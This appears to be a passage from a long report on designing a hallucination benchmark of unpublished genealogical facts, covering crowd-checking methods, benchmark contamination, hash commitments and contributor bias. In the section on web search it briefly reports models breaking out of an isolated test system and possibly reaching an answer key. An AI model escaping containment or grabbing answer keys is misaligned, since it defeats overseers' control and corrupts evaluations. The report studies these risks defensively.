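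The method depends on readers making mistakes independently. If A and B had both relied on the same faulty family tree, their agreement would have raised both their scores and overturned a correct majority. Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they combined gold questions with this kind of joint estimate. If their model of how people make mistakes was wrong, the joint estimate needed almost half the questions to be gold and still did worse than scoring people on the gold questions alone.

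### When only one person knows the answer

The method fails immediately when the descendant is the only person who can say where Averill is buried. The descendant's answer is then also the majority answer, so the descendant appears to have made no mistakes, and the next round gives the same answer even more weight.

Walter and Irwig (1988) show in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that the method needs at least three readers for yes-or-no questions. Each reader has two unknown error rates: how often they say yes when the truth is no, and how often they say no when the truth is yes. The share of questions whose true answer is yes is also unknown. With R readers there are 2R + 1 unknowns, and the readers' combined answers provide 2^R − 1 independent figures to estimate them from, which is too few when R is less than 3.

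| Readers | Unknowns | Independent figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Estimating readers' error rates from their answers alone takes at least three readers, unless the organisers already know some of the rates. If a single reader says yes to 60 out of 100 questions, the organisers can't tell whether the reader is always right and the true answer to 60 of them is yes, or whether the reader says yes 60 per cent of the time whatever the question is.

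Even with three readers, estimates of their error rates can be very uncertain. Walter and Irwig use the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs, with no definitive diagnosis to check their readings against. The method estimates that one reader missed about 36 per cent of the real cases and the other two about 24 and 25 per cent. But the standard error of the 36 per cent estimate is 17 percentage points, and the results are also consistent with the other two readers tending to make the same mistakes.

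Organisers can get to three readers by sending other genealogists the photograph of the sexton's book and the rest of the evidence. But readers who have the same documents may all make the same mistake. If the descendant has never heard of the cousin called Thomas Averill, the file won't mention him, and three careful readers will agree on the wrong man.

### Finding people through adverts

In *Quizz*, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) used Google's advertising system to recruit unpaid participants who knew about particular subjects, such as the symptoms of diseases or the names of film directors. A typical advert invited people to test how well they could recognise symptoms. Those who clicked got a multiple-choice quiz that mixed gold questions with questions whose answers the researchers wanted to collect.

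The system measured how much information each person supplied. If a question has *n* options and the person chooses the right one with probability *q*, each answer is worth

log₂ n + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ [(1 − q)/(n − 1)] bits.

With four options, guessing gives no information, 60 per cent accuracy gives about 0.4 bits per answer, and 90 per cent gives about 1.4. A person with 60 per cent accuracy would therefore have to answer about three and a half times as many questions as one with 90 per cent to provide the same information. Because the system had to estimate *q* from the gold questions, it also allowed for uncertainty about each person and, at every step, chose either another gold question or a real one, depending on which would be more useful.

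Quizz sent each visitor's total back to Google as though it were the value of a sale, and the advertising software learned to show the adverts where they brought in the most information. This attracted people with medical knowledge, which the researchers had doubted it could do. They came from health websites such as the Mayo Clinic's, where most readers were well-informed members of the public.

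In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on the adverts and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. The share who answered rose from about 20 per cent at the start of the month to 51 per cent at the end. In a separate comparison, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich spent the same amount on targeted and untargeted campaigns for the same quiz. The targeted campaign brought in 2,866 answers, compared with 279 for the untargeted one.

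Across eight quizzes, the advertising cost an average of 12 cents per answer at an estimated accuracy of 95 per cent, and 16 cents at 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, an answer about disease symptoms cost 2 cents, while one about which artist recorded a song cost 54 cents. The music answers cost more because the quiz covered so many genres that few people knew them all. A quiz on English parish records could have the same problem, since someone who knows Dorset's records may not know Durham's.

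Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also hired workers online, some for 5 cents a question and others for $5 to $15 an hour, with bonuses for good scores. Most did barely better than guessing, and the best got 68 per cent right over 40 questions. Unpaid people who didn't know the subject usually gave up after a few questions, while paid workers had a reason to carry on. But the adverts targeted people interested in the subject and the job listings didn't, so the comparison doesn't show that paying knowledgeable people would make their answers worse.

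For private facts, adverts could find new contributors and people to check evidence, such as someone who reads old handwriting or knows the chapels around Coldwell. But Quizz relied on several good users answering the same question, which is impossible if only one person knows where Averill is buried. If two people who are each right 90 per cent of the time independently choose the same one of two answers, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1. With one person, the odds are 9 to 1.

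### Simulated lenses

*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) asked volunteers to mark anything that looked like a gravitational lens in some 430,000 images cut from a sky survey. A gravitational lens is a massive galaxy, or group of galaxies, that bends the light of an object behind it, so that the object appears as an arc, a ring or several separate images. Lenses are rare and easy to confuse with other things. About 37,000 people classified images 11 million times in eight months and narrowed the search to 3,381 images, which volunteers then examined again.

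The gold questions were real survey images to which the researchers had added simulated lenses, and images that experts had checked and found to have no lens. At first, two in every five images were gold. The researchers lowered the share in stages to one in ten and kept it there so that volunteers would stay alert. Volunteers knew the project included gold images but could not tell which they were until after answering, when they received a message showing whether they were right.

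A program used these answers to estimate how often each volunteer recognised a lens and how often they correctly dismissed an image without one. It then used both rates to update the probability that a new image contained a lens. The researchers expected about two lenses in every 10,000 images. If a volunteer is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of gold image, their report of a lens multiplies the odds by nine. One report therefore raises the probability from 0.02 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and four reports from equally good volunteers raise it to 57 per cent.

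Marshall and colleagues point out that someone who is always wrong would be as useful as someone who is always right, because the program would learn to believe the opposite. A contributor who always names the wrong churchyard would be less useful, because ruling out Coldwell still leaves every other burial ground in the county.

The researchers estimated from the gold images that the final sample would contain over 90 per cent of the lenses and that 30 per cent of that sample would be real lenses. But they had removed simulated lenses that were likely to be hard to spot, so these estimates apply only to lenses like the ones they kept. Organisers who make gold questions by altering transcriptions can be certain of the answers, but they will have the same difficulty, because the errors they invent may be easier to find than the ones people make.

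A newer Space Warps project used experts' opinions as the gold answers. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 769 volunteers made 150,000 classifications of possible lenses from the Euclid space telescope, grading them as definite, probable, possible or not lenses. The team measured the volunteers' skill with 48 training images. The correct grade for each image was the consensus of about 50 researchers who had graded the candidates earlier.

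Volunteers did best on images without lenses, for which one researcher's opinion was worth only 1.9 volunteers' opinions. The project could have used volunteers to discard 70 per cent of the non-lenses before any researcher looked, but it would also have lost 1.5 per cent of the definite and probable lenses. Volunteers and researchers both often disagreed among themselves about the middle grades. Holloway and colleagues accept that the researchers can be wrong and would prefer to calibrate everyone against lenses that later measurements have confirmed.

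When they measured a researcher's skill, they recalculated the consensus without that researcher's grades. Otherwise researchers are partly compared with themselves, which noticeably inflates their scores in a panel of three or five. The same precaution would suit a panel of genealogists.

Simulated lenses are still needed, even with better software. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (2026) describes the search of Euclid's next and much larger set of images, in which volunteers still get feedback on simulated lenses.

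### Animals and birds

Snapshot Serengeti asks volunteers to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. It gives them no training or entrance test. Several people look at each set of images, and a program takes the most common answer. In *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, five researchers with long experience of identifying wildlife examined 4,149 sets that contained animals. The volunteers' combined answer matched the researchers' species identification 96.6 per cent of the time.

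The experts decided that 30 of the 142 sets in disagreement were impossible to identify, but the website didn't offer "impossible" as an answer, so the volunteers could only be wrong. Without those sets, agreement rises to about 97.3 per cent. Readers who check hobbyists' evidence need to be able to answer "can't tell", just as a model can in a fair test.

A later paper, *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, puts the project's overall accuracy at 97.9 per cent, compared with 85 to 95 per cent for other projects that trained their volunteers. The tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that several untrained people are more accurate than one trained person. Accuracy also varies between projects that combine answers in the same way. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports 93.5 per cent for AmazonCam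 Tambopata, another camera project.

Checking volunteers against experts takes a lot of the experts' time. For *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images*, three members of the research team had to agree on the number of iguanas in each of 4,345 photographs before they could measure the volunteers' accuracy. Genealogists can spend days on one ancestor, so they could not build a gold set that large. A few dozen well-documented cases would be more realistic.

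eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's database of bird sightings, looks for improbable reports instead. Its filters set the highest count of each species that is normal for a region and a time of year. If somebody reports more than that, or a bird that doesn't normally occur there, a volunteer reviewer for the region examines the report and may ask for a photograph or a fuller description.

Similar filters for family history would be easy to write, and could flag a birth to a mother aged 60 or a burial in a churchyard that had not yet opened. They would also flag many true facts, including Averill's burial outside his own parish. Reviewers would spend much of their time on these true facts, which are the most useful items in the collection because a model is least able to guess them.

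On iNaturalist, people post photographs of plants and animals and other users identify them. A record becomes "research grade" if it meets certain standards and more than two-thirds of its identifiers agree. In its recent accuracy experiments, iNaturalist has asked experienced identifiers to look at random samples of records and compared their answers with the existing ones. This would be a sensible way to audit a collection of private facts if each fact came with evidence the identifiers could examine.

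### Applying these methods to private facts

In nearly all of these projects, volunteers judge evidence that others can also see, such as a photograph that may show a zebra. Organisers can therefore collect several opinions, compare them with an expert's and find out who is reliable. The exception is an eBird sighting without a photograph, where the reviewer never saw the bird and has to rely on the description and what is known about the observer.

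An item with no evidence attached is like that sighting. Once the contributor sends a photograph of the sexton's book and the documents that identify Averill, checking the item becomes much more like grading a possible lens. Three or more readers can independently read the entry and judge the argument, and the organisers can mix in gold cases to see which readers are careful. Before showing the evidence, the organisers could also ask readers where they would expect Averill to be buried, which would give a rough idea of how easy the answer is to guess.

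Gold questions are much less useful for testing contributors. They work on lens-spotters because nobody can tell a simulated lens from a real one in advance, so people have to take the same care with both. But contributors always know which items are their own. Someone could read 20 burial entries perfectly for the organisers and then submit a record of a wheelwright who never existed. Detecting invented records takes other methods, such as asking to see the original register.

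Sending the evidence to more people also makes it more likely to leak. Before the check, the descendant and the sexton's family may have been the only people who knew about the entry. Each of the three readers who check it gets a photograph of the page, and could upload it to a transcription tool or post it on a family history forum.

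## Whether private questions stay out of training data

The third premise is that the answers are not in the models' training data. Items could leak through the readers who check the evidence, or through the test itself, which sends the question to every company whose model takes part. Even if the premise is true when a contributor submits an item, it may not be a year later.

### The fact, the question and the answer key

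A leak can involve the fact, the question or the answer key. In this example, the fact is that Averill, the wheelwright, is buried in St Anne's churchyard, Coldwell. If a cousin adds this to a public family tree, a model may learn it even if its developer never comes across the test. A model that then names St Anne's is not hallucinating, since it has a basis for the answer, but the item no longer tests how it handles an unpublished fact. The question is the wording used to identify Averill and ask where he is buried. The answer key pairs the question with its answer, so a model trained on it can repeat the answer.

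When the facts are unpublished, a leaked question can distort the results more than a leaked answer key. The model should abstain on such questions, and a developer can train it to do so without knowing the answers. Suppose a model guesses 5 per cent of the items correctly, gets 35 per cent wrong and abstains on the rest. If a random tenth of the items leaks and the developer trains the model to abstain on them, its wrong answers would fall to about 31.5 per cent of all items.

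| | No leak | Model learns the keys to a tenth | Model learns to abstain on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Wrong | 35% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Abstained | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| Hallucination rate | 36.8% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Share of questions answered | 40% | 46% | 36% |

Learning the answer keys nearly triples the model's accuracy but leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because the leaked items drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. The model also answers a larger share of the questions, which makes it look more prone to guessing than it is. Learning to abstain lowers both the hallucination rate and the share of questions answered. If the training covered every item in the test, the hallucination rate would fall to zero, but the model might still invent burial places for ancestors who aren't in the test.

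*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by the defence that fails to stop them. Keeping a test private stops only direct leaks, in which the test items get into the training text. It doesn't help if the documents behind the items are public, as with a private genomics test based on published case reports. It also doesn't help if the answer becomes public before the model's training ends, if new questions follow a familiar pattern, or if the model finds the answer during the test.

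Questions based on private records are more likely to stay out of training data because their source documents are also unpublished, though this advantage lasts only while the documents stay private. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination in only 1.1 per cent of Winogrande, a test whose creators wrote it from scratch without using the internet. Tests based on web pages generally had more contamination.

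### How a private fact becomes public

Relatives may well be the most common source of leaks. LDS365 reports that FamilySearch's shared family tree grew by more than 163 million people in 2025. A descendant who once mentioned the sexton's book to a cousin can't rule out that Averill is among them. Facts also spread from site to site, as the Hagenbuch family's historian found when text from the family's website turned up on a memorial page.

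Archives are another source. FamilySearch has billions of digitised records, but people had indexed only a small portion, so finding a name in the rest meant reading page by page. Its software now transcribes the handwriting and lets users search for any word in the text. FamilySearch's *Full-Text Search* reports nearly 2 billion searchable records in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and warns that the transcripts contain errors. *What's New from FamilySearch at RootsTech 2026* (Genealogy's Star, 2026) reports that the tool grew from 100 million images in 2024 to 1.2 billion in 2025.

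Much of FamilySearch's collection is still hard to search. In March 2026 the genealogy blog Genea-Musings (2026) counted 24,604 browsable image collections without transcripts. Its *Added and Updated FamilySearch Record Collections* (2026) reported 6,718 searchable collections by the end of July, 42 more than a week earlier. FamilySearch also keeps adding ordinary indexed records. Its *New Free Historical Records from 31 Countries* (2026) announced 302 million in September, including 96 million civil, parish and military records from the United Kingdom.

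A fact from a filmed but untranscribed register is therefore a poor choice for a test of unpublished facts, since anyone may be able to search for it next year. The sexton's book is safer, but another document may record the same burial. English parishes used to send yearly copies of their registers to the bishop, and Coldwell's copy for 1847 could be in the next batch made searchable. A record that people can search on FamilySearch isn't necessarily in any model's training data, but people who find it there may copy it into family trees and forums.

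Contributors can't promise that a fact is unpublished, but they can report that they searched for it in certain places on a certain date and found nothing. The organisers can repeat the search before each use. Anyone searching should use Averill's name and leave out Coldwell, and should not ask a chatbot to run the search.

### What the test itself gives away

Researchers have often handed test questions to the companies they were testing. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had evaluated the models behind ChatGPT in its first year. In 90 of them, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed, and so exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. OpenAI's terms for its API, which other software uses to reach the models, ruled out such training. The total is an estimate of what OpenAI could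 have trained on, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it OpenAI used.

Some of the researchers also sent the right answers, either as examples for the model to follow or because they were using ChatGPT to mark replies. Organisers of a hobbyist test could easily do the same. If they ask a company's model whether "Marden Parva" matches the answer key, the company receives both the question and the key. To avoid this, they can have a person mark such short answers or use a model that runs on their own computer.

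Similar questions can be valuable to a company even if it never trains on the exact items. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts. Of the prompts sent in December 2024, 7.3 per cent were sent again word for word the next month.

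To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples. The versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a separate set of Arena questions. Their scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, so the Arena data had made the model better at Arena questions without making it more knowledgeable. Some of the researchers had entered their own models in the Arena and complained about how the site treated them, but this experiment doesn't depend on those complaints.

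A company that doesn't train on API data may still store it. Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026) quotes OpenAI's default of keeping abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, usage policy enforcement and services that store files for the customer. For its consumer chatbot, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with a separate rule for users who allow training. Organisers should therefore test through the API, even when the free website would be easier.

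### When the model can search the web

A model with web access may find the test online while taking it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined programs that search and read web pages before answering. They gave the programs six sets of published medical questions and checked whether the pages the programs read contained the name of the test, the question or its source, or the question with its answer.

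Their main example, Tongyi Deep Research, came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. On most of these, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 84 per cent when its search turned up only websites connected with such tests. When it found the question or its source but no answer, it scored 62 per cent, perhaps because it searched for longer when a question was hard. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4 per cent. The effect is modest because many questions had no answer online and the program could have solved others anyway.

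A program that searches the web can't find a fact that remains unpublished. But it may enter the question into a search engine, which gives another company the wording. If the organisers publish the answer with the first results, every later test with web access will measure whether the program can find their website.

| Route | What leaks | Effect on a closed-book test | Effect on a test with web search |
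|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's public tree | The fact | Possible in models trained after the tree went online | Immediate |
| A newly searchable archive | The fact | Possible in later models, if developers collect the text | Immediate, if the program can open the record |
| Questions sent to a model's developer | The question | Possible in that developer's later models | The same, and a search engine may also receive the question |
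| A company's model used for marking | The question and key | Possible in that company's later models | The same |
| Published results | Whatever the organisers print | Possible in anybody's later models | Immediate |
| Searching during the test | Whatever is online | None | The most direct risk |

Removing the search tool is enough for a plain chatbot, but perhaps not for a program that can run commands on a computer. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of the isolated system meant to contain them. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Asking a model about a grave doesn't require giving it the ability to run commands.

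### How far leaks move scores

One early way to measure contamination was to write new questions in the style of a published test and see whether models scored lower on them. GSM1k did this in 2024 for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. More recent studies reword the original questions or look for signs that a model can recite them.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and reworded versions. A model that knows the material should do about equally well on both. Small models that researchers had deliberately trained on the original test questions scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording, after an adjustment for how rewording changes difficulty. Models trained only on legitimate practice material showed no such advantage. Ranking 47 public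 models by the reworded questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by the originals, and no model moved more than three places.

That is reassuring about those models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The method can't detect contamination that affects all models equally, and a developer can evade it by also training on reworded questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct check on four newer base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out its whole question, any options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of the programming test HumanEval and 85 per cent of the science test OpenBookQA.

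The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores on 20 tests. The four models' averages fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and ERNIE went from first place to last. This overcorrects for the leaks they detected, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. But it shows that leaks can differ greatly between models, which can change their ranking.

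A hobbyist test would probably leak unevenly too, because only some companies would have received the questions, and even fewer would have received the answer keys. Its organisers therefore can't take much reassurance from the stable rankings that Xiao and Cheng found.

A model may be able to answer a test's questions even if it can't reproduce their text. All four base models reproduced 0.3 per cent or less of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but the facts behind trivia questions are all over the web. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 41 per cent of the questions in another test, HotpotQA, without the passages that were supposed to supply the answers. The paper treats this as a sign of leakage, but GPT-4o may have learned the facts elsewhere. Its score with the passages fell from 69 to 57 per cent when the questions were reworded,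 which is a better sign that it had learned the questions themselves. Even this is uncertain, because another model, Phi-4, did better on the reworded questions.

Organisers of a hobbyist test can reword questions too. If a model abstains on a question that may have been in its training data but answers a reworded version by confidently naming a churchyard, it has probably learned to recognise the original question without learning to abstain in general when it lacks the answer.

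### Using items once

The most reliable defence is to use each item in only one round of testing. The organisers could proceed as follows:

1. Search again for the fact and drop the item if it has appeared online.
2. Arrange in writing that the companies will not train on the questions or, if possible, store them.
3. Put the items to all the models within a day or two, so that no company can train on them between one model's turn and the next.
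4. Mark the replies without sending the keys to any company.
5. Retire the items and use new ones in the next round.

The organisers need no agreement for models with downloadable weights, because they can run them on a computer with no internet connection. For other models, the best available terms are usually called zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing nothing after the reply, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. A customer needs Anthropic's approval for these terms, and the company still keeps the results of its automatic safety checks.

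The terms can also differ by model. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic* reports that since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of storage for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Organisers would need to check the terms for each new model. They would also have to trust the company, since they cannot see what it has deleted.

If each item is used only once, four rounds a year with 300 items each would need 1,200 items. Fang and colleagues call the constant replacement of tests costly and unsustainable. Replacing only a quarter of the items each round would cut the first year's total to 525. It would also help detect leaks, because a model that abstains more often on old items than on new ones may have learned the old ones. CrowdFlower's workers similarly learned to recognise reused gold questions.

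That check is weak with so few items. If a model answers about 40 per cent of the questions, a gap of up to 13 percentage points between 225 old items and 75 new ones could easily be due to chance. The organisers should also assign items to rounds at random, because otherwise the new ones may simply be harder.

Marker strings, often called canaries, can help detect a leaked file. The organisers put the same long random string in every document that contains test questions. Developers can set their software to discard any document with that string, and a model that can reproduce it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. But a question that somebody retypes won't carry the string, and a model that fails to reproduce the string may still have trained on the questions.

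The organisers could also add a few invented people to the answer key, each with an arbitrary answer such as grave number 7413. If a model later gives that number for that person, it was probably trained on the key or a copy of it, even one made by hand.

### Fixing the answer before the test

If the items stay secret, readers may wonder whether the organisers changed an answer after seeing the replies. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text, can settle this. SHA-256, a widely used standard, always produces a code of 64 digits and letters. The same text always gives the same code (the code for "abc" starts with ba7816bf), but changing even one character gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, or to work backwards from the code to a text that is hard to guess.

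For Averill's grave, the organisers would take these steps:

1. Write the question and the key, "St Anne's churchyard, Coldwell", as one exact piece of text.
2. Have a computer generate a random string, called a salt, such as 7c1e09b4d2f85a6630e1947bc8d2a5f1, and put it in front of the text.
3. Calculate the hash of the whole thing and publish it with a date and an item number, in a place where they can't alter it later, such as a printed journal.
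4. Run the test, keeping the text and the salt secret.
5. Publish the text and the salt when they retire the item.

Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the journal. If they match, the organisers had settled on Coldwell before the test.

The salt is necessary because the answer is easy to guess. After the test, a model's developer has the question and can learn the format from items the organisers have retired. If the county has 600 burial grounds, then without the salt an employee could hash each name in turn and find the one that matches the published hash in well under a second.

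The salt above is one of 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible strings. Trying all of them with one churchyard would take about 10^19 years, even at a trillion attempts a second. Every item needs its own salt, because a shared one would become public with the first retired item and expose the others.

A matching hash doesn't show that the descendant identified the right Thomas Averill, or that nobody leaked the answer. Dishonest organisers could also publish one hash for Coldwell and another for Marden Parva, then reveal whichever suited them. To rule this out, organisers should number all the hashes and eventually reveal the text behind every one, including any dropped items.

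### The case for an open test

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, want almost the opposite of a secret test. They argue that developers should be able to run a test as often as they like, everyone should be able to see its questions, code and scores, and experts should help build it from the start.

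They argue for repeatable tests because developers who can't practise in private will practise on the public leaderboard. In 2015, one team in an image-recognition contest submitted 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. An open test lets other people reproduce the results, contribute questions and help maintain it. Norman and colleagues concede that experts are expensive, but point out that many teams can use the same expert answers and reuse them on each new generation of models.

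The researchers learned the value of involving experts early from a case study with 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnoses. One of them, a political consultant, helped write the voting questions and their answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a physician supplied only the answers. They put all 64 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and used software to score the model's replies and the experts' answers on 12 measures related to hallucination.

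On the medical questions, the physician got a considerably worse overall hallucination score than the model, mainly because the software counted more factual claims in his answers (an average score of 14.93, against 4.97 for the model). He also cited no sources (he told the researchers he would cite "med school" if he had to), which is normal for doctors talking to patients.

Since the physician's answers were supposed to be the ground truth, the scores show a fault in the measures. The study involved one physician, one consultant and one model that was already old, so it can't show how common the fault is. It does support letting contributors help write the questions and the marking rules. A genealogist would know, for instance, that "Coldwell" and "St Anne's" can be the same correct answer. But the study doesn't compare an open test with a secret one, and none of the three objections Norman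 and colleagues answer is about contamination.

Their case for openness still applies to a hobbyist test. Secret answer keys may contain mistakes that outsiders would have caught. ElephantBench's key includes "Mombasa" for Barack Obama's birthplace, and people can object to this only because Pan and colleagues published that example. Secrecy can also hide favouritism. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

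The harm done by publishing a question depends on the kind of fact it asks about. A model is supposed to have had a chance to learn a baptism date in a public register. Publishing a question about that date still risks inflating the model's score, but experts can write new questions from the same register. Publishing Averill's burial place, however, makes the item permanently useless as a test of unpublished facts. What Norman and colleagues say about reusing expert answers doesn't hold for items like this one.

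Delayed release would address much of their objection. The organisers could publish the retired items a year after a round, for example, with the evidence, the salts and every model's replies. Readers could then challenge the answer keys, and the organisers could correct the old scores, though any mistakes would stay in the results until then. The contributors would have to agree to this in advance, partly because some records may concern living relatives.

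Outside auditors could catch some of those mistakes sooner. A few genealogists could rework a sample of the answer keys, and an independent group could run the test again on the same day, though each auditor is one more person who might leak the items. The organisers could also use the disclosure form that Angulo and colleagues propose, which records for each run whether the tester has controlled each kind of leak, and accepts "unknown" as an answer. Only 5 per cent of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues audited reported fully on direct leaks, and none addressed all five kinds of leak.

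A public sample alongside the private set, like the one Artificial Analysis published from AA-Omniscience, would give developers something to practise on. If a model does much better on the public items than on similar private ones, it has probably learned the sample.

The published sample could also teach models the private set's pattern. If everyone in the sample was buried in the next parish, a model can learn to name the next parish. The experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that this sort of practice can raise a score without any wider improvement. The sample should therefore include people buried in their own parish as well as exceptions like Averill. Including answerable questions in both sets would expose a model trained to abstain on anything resembling parish history, because its accuracy would fall.

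## Whose facts get tested

Suppose contributors supply 2,000 items with correct answers, nothing leaks, and a model invents an answer to 30 per cent of them. The fourth premise is that this figure applies beyond those items to what statisticians call a target population, the group a figure is meant to describe. There are at least three possible target populations here: all obscure facts, the obscure questions people ask chatbots, and the subjects hobbyists enjoy.

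### One model, three rates

The numbers in this table are made up. They describe a model that invents answers more often on some subjects than on others, and three populations with different mixes of those subjects.

| Subject | Questions on which the model invents an answer | Share of hobbyists' items | Share of users' obscure questions | Share of all obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and local history in Europe and North America | 20% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
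| Family and local history elsewhere | 50% | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Rules, prices and services in small places | 35% | 0% | 80% | 35% |
| Overall rate | | 24.5% | 35% | 43% |

Each overall rate averages the percentages in the first column, weighted by the shares. For the hobbyists' items, this gives 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 50 = 24.5 per cent. All three rates are correct for the same model. An English genealogist deciding whether to trust a chatbot needs a rate like the first, while a town council that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions needs the second.

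A hallucination rate for all obscure facts would be hard to interpret, though it would be the most impressive result. Badhe and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on a definition of long-tail knowledge. Some count how often a fact appears in text, while others ask which communities the text leaves out. Nobody has a list of obscure facts to sample from, and even counting them is arbitrary. The sexton's entry for Thomas Averill could be one fact or four (his name, his age, his trade and the position of his grave). Users' questions are easier to define because AI companies have logs of them, but outside organisers would have to ask volunteers to donate their chat histories.

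Models perform differently on different subjects. Badhe and colleagues cite a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States and much worse on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. Both the language and the country changed, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Badhe and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a consistent failure on a small group of cases, as when a medical program with high overall accuracy keeps missing one rare but aggressive cancer.

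### Who the contributors would be

Contributors drawn from genealogists could be a narrow group. *Who Counts as an Ancestor?* (Combs-Bennett, 2025) reports the largest recent survey of genealogists in this area, with 1,164 respondents, mostly Americans, who answered in 2022. Nearly 95 per cent were non-Hispanic white, compared with 57.8 per cent of the US population. Only 0.77 per cent, about nine people, were Black, compared with 12.4 per cent of the population. Of all respondents, 86 per cent were women and 36 per cent had a household income above $100,000.

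The survey reached people mainly through lineage societies such as the Daughters of the American Revolution, which admit only people who can document descent from particular ancestors. Combs-Bennett therefore warns against treating the respondents as typical of all genealogists. Of the 1,052 respondents mapped in the United States, 206 lived in Virginia, where Combs-Bennett had professional contacts, and none lived in Wyoming. In an earlier survey, Pamela Drake reached 4,109 respondents through online genealogy groups in 2001, and 72 per cent of them were women.

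Many more people are interested in family history than belong to lineage societies. Pew Research Center (2022) found that 34 per cent of Black adults in the United States had researched their family history online, and 76 per cent had talked to relatives about it. In Ipsos' *Majority of Americans think knowing their ancestry is important* (2021), 33 per cent of all adults said that they or a close blood relative had researched their ancestry online. The Ipsos figure includes research by relatives, so Black Americans seem to be at least as likely as other Americans to do this research. If a hobbyist test had very few Black contributors, the most likely reason would be where the organisers had recruited.

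Local history societies have their own geographical slant. According to a survey of the Royal Australian Historical Society's members (RAHS, 2025), the typical member lives in Sydney and joined more than ten years ago. Half of the respondents take part in local or family history groups, which would make the society a good place to recruit. But only 26 per cent of members responded, and they are probably the keener ones.

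### Whose lives left records

Recruiting more widely would not give every contributor the same records. The Pew Research Center explains that Black Americans often struggle to trace their ancestors before the 1870 census because records from slavery are handwritten, badly kept or lost. The 1850 and 1860 census schedules generally listed enslaved people by owner, without their names. In Pew's survey, 34 per cent of Black adults were not sure whether their ancestors had been enslaved.

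Combs-Bennett calls this inequality documentary privilege. Wealthy, literate and landowning people left wills, deeds and tax records that their descendants can use, while enslaved people often appear in such papers only as property. Even Averill, a village wheelwright, has a marriage entry, a death certificate and a line in the sexton's book, but someone enslaved in Georgia who died in the same month may have none of these.

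Strict rules of evidence would widen the gap. If organisers accept only items with a photograph of an original document, they will reject most of what Black families know from talking to relatives. Relaxing the rule would make more of the answer keys wrong. One compromise is to accept items that rest on indirect evidence, such as an estate inventory that gives a first name and an age, and have people who know those records check them. Organisers could look for these reviewers in the Afro-American Historical and Genealogical Society.

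### What online family trees leave out

Researchers have measured some of these gaps in online family trees. For *Quantitative analysis of population-scale family trees with millions of relatives*, Kaplanis, Gordon and colleagues (2018) downloaded 86 million public profiles from the genealogy website Geni. They worried that better-off people would be over-represented, so they compared about 1,000 profiles with the death certificates of everyone who died in Vermont between 1985 and 2010. The two groups matched by more than 98 per cent in their mix of education levels, of birthplaces and of causes of death.

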